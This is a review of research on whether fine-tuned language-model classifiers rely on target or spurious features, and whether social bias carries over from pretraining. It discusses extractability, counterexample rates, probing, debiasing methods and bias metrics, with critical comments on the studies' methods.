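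Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two quantities explain whether a classifier uses the target feature, which determines the label, or a spurious one. The first is relative extractability, the spurious feature's codelength divided by the target feature's. A higher ratio means that the target is easier to learn relative to the spurious feature. The second is the rate of counterexamples, the share of training examples that have the spurious feature without the target.

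They first trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is just as easy to detect, a counterexample rate of 0.1% was enough to bring the error to zero. When the target was whether the first number equaled the last, its codelength was about a thousand times the spurious feature's, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the training data.

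For the main experiment they generated English sentences from templates and fine-tuned several models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. These are three of the pairings:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Sentence with both | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verb agrees with its subject | The noun before the verb is singular | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman |
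| "Ever" appears where grammar allows it | The sentence contains a negation | No student who was wrong ever resigned | The student who was not wrong ever resigned |
| The verb lacks an object only where grammar allows it | The main verb is in the past tense | I knew what he recognized yesterday | I knew what he recognized someone yesterday |

Variations on these gave 20 datasets. Each began with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither, and Lovering and colleagues then added counterexamples at rates from 0.1% to 50%. For each dataset they recorded the lowest rate at which the classifier's F1 score exceeded 0.99. The table gives the rank correlation of that rate with three measures:

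| Model | Relative extractability | Codelength of the spurious feature | Codelength of the target feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| Recurrent network on GloVe | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

BERT needed fewer counterexamples to use the target feature when the target was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. When the target was the easier of the two, classifiers often used it without any counterexamples. When it was much harder to extract, they could fail to use it, even though BERT learned every target almost perfectly when no spurious feature was available. For RoBERTa, the codelength of the spurious feature alone predicts the result about as well as the ratio of the two features' codelengths.

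There are only twenty datasets, and they are not independent because they share templates. Even if they were independent, a 95% interval around BERT's correlation would run from about −0.6 to −0.9. When Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by the area under the loss curve instead, the correlation was −0.64 for BERT and close to zero for the network on GloVe.

These codelengths describe how quickly the whole network learns a feature during fine-tuning, because no part of it was frozen. The target's codelength was measured by training the network to tell sentences with both features from counterexamples, since sentences with only the target are hard to generate. A classifier whose training data include counterexamples has to learn nearly the same distinction. The correlation is therefore partly between two measures of the same difficulty, and codelengths from a frozen encoder might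 be worse predictors.

Lovering and colleagues leave open whether extractability causes a classifier to use a feature. They suggest testing this by first training the encoder on another task, such as parsing, that makes the target feature easier to extract, and then checking whether it needs fewer counterexamples. Nobody seems to have repeated the main experiment on newer encoders such as ModernBERT.

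In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) later found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a target feature and negatively if it did not. Across three tasks, as the target became harder to extract, the counterexample rate needed for a high reward on counterexamples rose from 1% to 5% and then 50%. This supports the claim about encoders only indirectly, because GPT-2 is a text generator and the study left out runs in which training failed.

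### More pretraining, fewer counterexamples

Pretraining changes how many counterexamples a classifier needs. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa, which had seen about 30 billion. They paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 tasks. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", and no negative sentence has either. They fine-tuned each model on these tasks, then tested the resulting classifiers on sentences that have only one of the two features.

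They also fine-tuned the models on each feature separately. Most reached nearly perfect scores, even on new sentence templates, except that models with less than 100 million words of pretraining did poorly on two of the linguistic features. Yet when both kinds of feature fitted the labels, the models with little pretraining mostly chose the surface one. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced up to 1% of the training data with counterexamples:

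| Words of pretraining text | Rate of counterexamples at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Mixed results with no counterexamples |

The preference also depended on the surface feature. The public RoBERTa usually used a linguistic feature rather than the presence of "the", even though "the" fitted the training labels perfectly. Most of the models made little use of sentence length but strongly favoured title-style capitals. When these capitals were paired with irregular past-tense verbs, 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences were enough to change which feature the public RoBERTa used, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

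Warstadt and colleagues conclude that an encoder learns to represent linguistic features long before it learns to prefer them. Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis suggests a simpler explanation, that further pretraining makes linguistic features easier to extract even after accuracy has reached its ceiling. Warstadt and colleagues did not measure codelength, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Their models also differed in more than the amount of pretraining. Those trained on less text were often smaller, and the public RoBERTa was trained on other kinds of text.

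### Properties that the task never needed

Probing a classifier after training does not necessarily reveal which features it uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that a trained model can encode properties that its task gave it no reason to learn.

Researchers kept only the MNLI pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense couldn't help to predict the label. They trained some sentence encoders on these pairs and others on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed all of them for tense. For an encoder that averages the outputs of a recurrent network, the probe was 82.8% accurate after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on ordinary ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar when they repeated the experiment with whether the subject or the object was singular or plural. The words that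 reveal tense in the probe's test data did not appear in its training data, so the probe was not just memorising them.

Most of this information came from the GloVe vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to 63.1% after training on past-tense pairs and 63.8% after training on ordinary pairs. The two accuracies are still above guessing and again hardly differ.

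Another experiment used an artificial task in which the label depends only on whether two strings start with the same letter. Half the strings had the letter "c" inserted at random. A probe predicted whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance, although the letter had nothing to do with the label. Encoders with smaller vectors held less of this irrelevant information.

The experiment used recurrent networks and sums of word vectors as encoders, not transformers. BERT carries over far more information from pretraining than GloVe does, so a fine-tuned BERT should hold even more that its task does not need. The experiment also doesn't show whether an encoder uses information that its task does not need. If an encoder is trained only on past-tense sentences, tense can't help it learn the task, but its answers might still change if it were given a present-tense sentence.

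### Debiased classifiers that encode more of the bias

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found in most of their comparisons that when training made a classifier rely less on word overlap, its representations contained more information about overlap.

The methods they studied all use a second, weak model that learns the shortcut. In debiased focal loss, the main model's loss on an example is

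−(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m,

where p_m and p_b are the probabilities that the main model and the weak model give to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.01. If it gives the correct label only 0.1, the weight is 0.81. Training therefore concentrates on the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. A second method, product of experts, adds the two models' log probabilities during training, so that the main model has little left to learn from easy examples. A third, confidence regularisation, trains the main model to be less confident where the weak model does well.

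Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with and without these methods. They then trained a linear probe on the [CLS] vector to detect whether all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first, and computed the compression ratio. They also tested each classifier on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to defeat the shortcut. The last column gives its accuracy on pairs that share their words but are not cases of entailment:

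| Version of BERT | Compression for word overlap | Accuracy on pairs that defy the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained | 1.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned normally | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, both models trained together | 4.9 | 74.0% |

Word overlap is easiest to extract from the vectors of the classifier that performs best on pairs where the shortcut fails. Within one method, strengthening the debiasing by increasing γ raised the compression further. The result was similar for sentence pairs in which the second sentence is an unbroken part of the first, where compression rose from 3.2 to 4.7 and accuracy rose from 6.5% to 57.6%.

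One possible reason is that a classifier has to recognise overlapping pairs to treat them more cautiously. The re-weighted loss strongly rewards this, because overlapping pairs with an unexpected label now dominate training. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this explanation, but they accept that encoding more of a bias can be useful. Debiasing had little effect on nine other linguistic properties they probed for, so the vectors did not just become more informative overall.

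Two methods were exceptions to this pattern on SNLI, a similar dataset of sentence pairs. They lowered the compression for overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 and 4.1, but accuracy on the HANS pairs still improved. The correlation between compression and robustness was positive in six of seven combinations of dataset and bias. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, though, and the weakest two, 0.29 and −0.26, could easily be chance.

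These results do not contradict Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability before training the classifier. High extractability at that stage means that the shortcut is easy to learn. Extractability measured after training is a poor guide to whether the classifier relies on the shortcut, and testing for that requires examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Predicting accuracy from probe scores

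A developer choosing between encoders may care more about how accurate a classifier will be than about which features it will use. Probing takes much less computing time than fine-tuning. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) needed about 30 hours on a GPU to fine-tune for six GLUE tasks, compared with 0.7 hours to compute the vectors for their probes and 1.3 hours on a CPU to train the probes.

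"Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing" probed the first-token vector at each of 12 layers for seven properties, such as tense and the depth of the syntax tree, which gave 84 scores per model. For each GLUE task, it fitted a linear regression that predicts fine-tuned accuracy from three of these scores. With the best three scores, the error was between 42% (for RTE) and 81% (for QNLI) lower than with three random numbers.

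The 25 models behind these figures are five originals and 20 copies of four of them, damaged by further training on scrambled Wikipedia text for 500 to 6,000 steps. This damage lowers both probe scores and fine-tuned accuracy, so probe scores can help the regression just by reflecting how damaged a copy is. Copies of one original can also appear in both the regression's training data and its test data. On QQP, a task of recognising duplicate questions, RoBERTa and its copies scored above 90% and most other models about 80%, so probe scores that identify RoBERTa also help the regression. Zhu and colleagues argue that the copies are distinct enough, because a classifier could not tell from three probe scores which original a model came from. But the classifier's best accuracy was 8%, far below the 24% it would get by always answering "RoBERTa", which suggests a problem with the test.

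The search is a more serious problem. For each task, Zhu and colleagues report the best of the 95,284 possible sets of three scores out of 84, but they did not give the random numbers the same advantage by picking the best of as many random sets. Cross-validation does not correct for this, because they used the cross-validated error to choose the winner. When they repeated the study with a third of the probing data, the reductions were similar in size, but only 2 of the 18 winning scores were the same, so the particular scores chosen seem to mean little.

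Their results without a search are less impressive than they look. Using all 12 layers of one probing task reduced the error by about 40% on average, compared with a baseline regression on 12 random numbers. But that baseline fits noise when it has only 20 models to learn from. By a standard formula, predicting the average accuracy for every model would reduce the baseline's error by about 42%. With three random numbers, the reduction would be only 9%, so this problem does not explain the main result, though the search might.

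A fairer test would choose the three scores using one set of encoders, then use those scores to predict the accuracy of encoders with different origins. Even accurate predictions would not show which features the classifiers use, because two classifiers can be equally accurate on GLUE while relying on different shortcuts.

### Social bias before and after fine-tuning

Researchers have tested social bias more often than any other property to see whether it carries over from a pretrained model to a classifier. Many researchers measure stereotypes in word vectors or in a masked-word head, assuming that classifiers built on them will inherit the stereotypes.

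The usual measure for word vectors is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word w and two lists of words, A (such as "career" words) and B (such as "family" words), it computes

s(w) = average cosine of w with A − average cosine of w with B,

and compares the totals for male and female words. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, changed word vectors to make them more or less biased by this measure. They then trained hundreds of systems on the results, with the vectors frozen. The systems either worked out what a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech, in English or Spanish.

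No correlation was consistent across tasks and settings. The clearest, for pronouns with word2vec vectors, was moderate and disappeared with fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for recall was positive with one way of changing the vectors and negative with the other. The study used static vectors, so it is only indirect evidence about BERT.

Part of the problem was a mismatch between the measures. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the data used to test each system. The correlations for pronouns became moderate to high, while those for hate speech stayed close to zero. A system built on vectors with a WEAT score of zero still had F1 scores that differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and other sentences.

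Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, ran a more relevant test with RoBERTa. The first task was to predict people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much more probability the masked-word head gave to "she" than to "he" in sentences about each occupation. After fine-tuning, they compared how often the classifier recognised the occupation in women's and men's biographies. The second task was to detect toxic comments, where the classifier may label harmless mentions of a group as toxic.

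The two kinds of bias had a correlation of 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. Steed and colleagues then changed the encoder before fine-tuning to see whether the classifier's bias would change too, but it hardly did. After they removed gender directions from the word embeddings, the classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often from men's biographies as from women's. When they replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, the resulting classifier's biases across occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the pretrained version. For toxicity the correlation was 0.64, and the typical bias fell somewhat, but the largest biases remained.

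The fine-tuning data explained most of the original correlation. A 10% increase in the share of women among an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in how often the classifier recognised women relative to men. Reducing the masked-word head's bias by the amount that debiasing reduced it for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. The pretraining text and the biographies presumably contain the same stereotypes, which makes the two biases correlate without one causing the other.

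However, balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation barely changed the classifier's biases, so the share of women must be a proxy for subtler differences between the biographies. Removing mentions of groups from the toxicity data helped only when the model had no pretraining. Pretraining therefore still matters, although the bias of the masked-word head does not show how. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that earlier work in vision found that pretraining bias affects the finished model only if the fine-tuning data are scarce or biased.

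Training a model to reduce bias before the main task can also have a lasting effect. Steed and colleagues cite Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), who found that fine-tuning a model this way first could help with later tasks. This fine-tuning changes far more of the encoder than removing a few directions from its word embeddings does.

Some reports of a strong link between an encoder's representations and a later classifier's behavior depend on the data used to measure it. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure of gender bias inside language models that had correlated strongly with classifiers' bias when both were computed on the same dataset. When the internal measure was computed on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variance in the classifiers' bias. A high correlation on shared data is therefore not evidence of a general property of the encoder, though it may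 still be useful to a developer who has the task's texts.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly studies text generators instead. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports the negative result in its title and notes in its literature review that different measures of a model's internal bias can disagree. By contrast, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found that bias carried over strongly in four large text generators. They tested which of two people the models took a pronoun to refer to, first by comparing the probabilities of the possible continuations and then with an ordinary prompt. Across 40 occupations, the gender biases measured by the two methods had correlations of at least 0.94.

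Prompting doesn't change the weights or the output layer, and Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure of bias throughout, so a close match is much less surprising than it would be after fine-tuning with a new task head. The correlation also describes the pattern of bias across occupations, not its size. In Llama 3 70B, prompting cut the average bias from 22% to 10%, but which occupations leaned male and which leaned female stayed largely the same.
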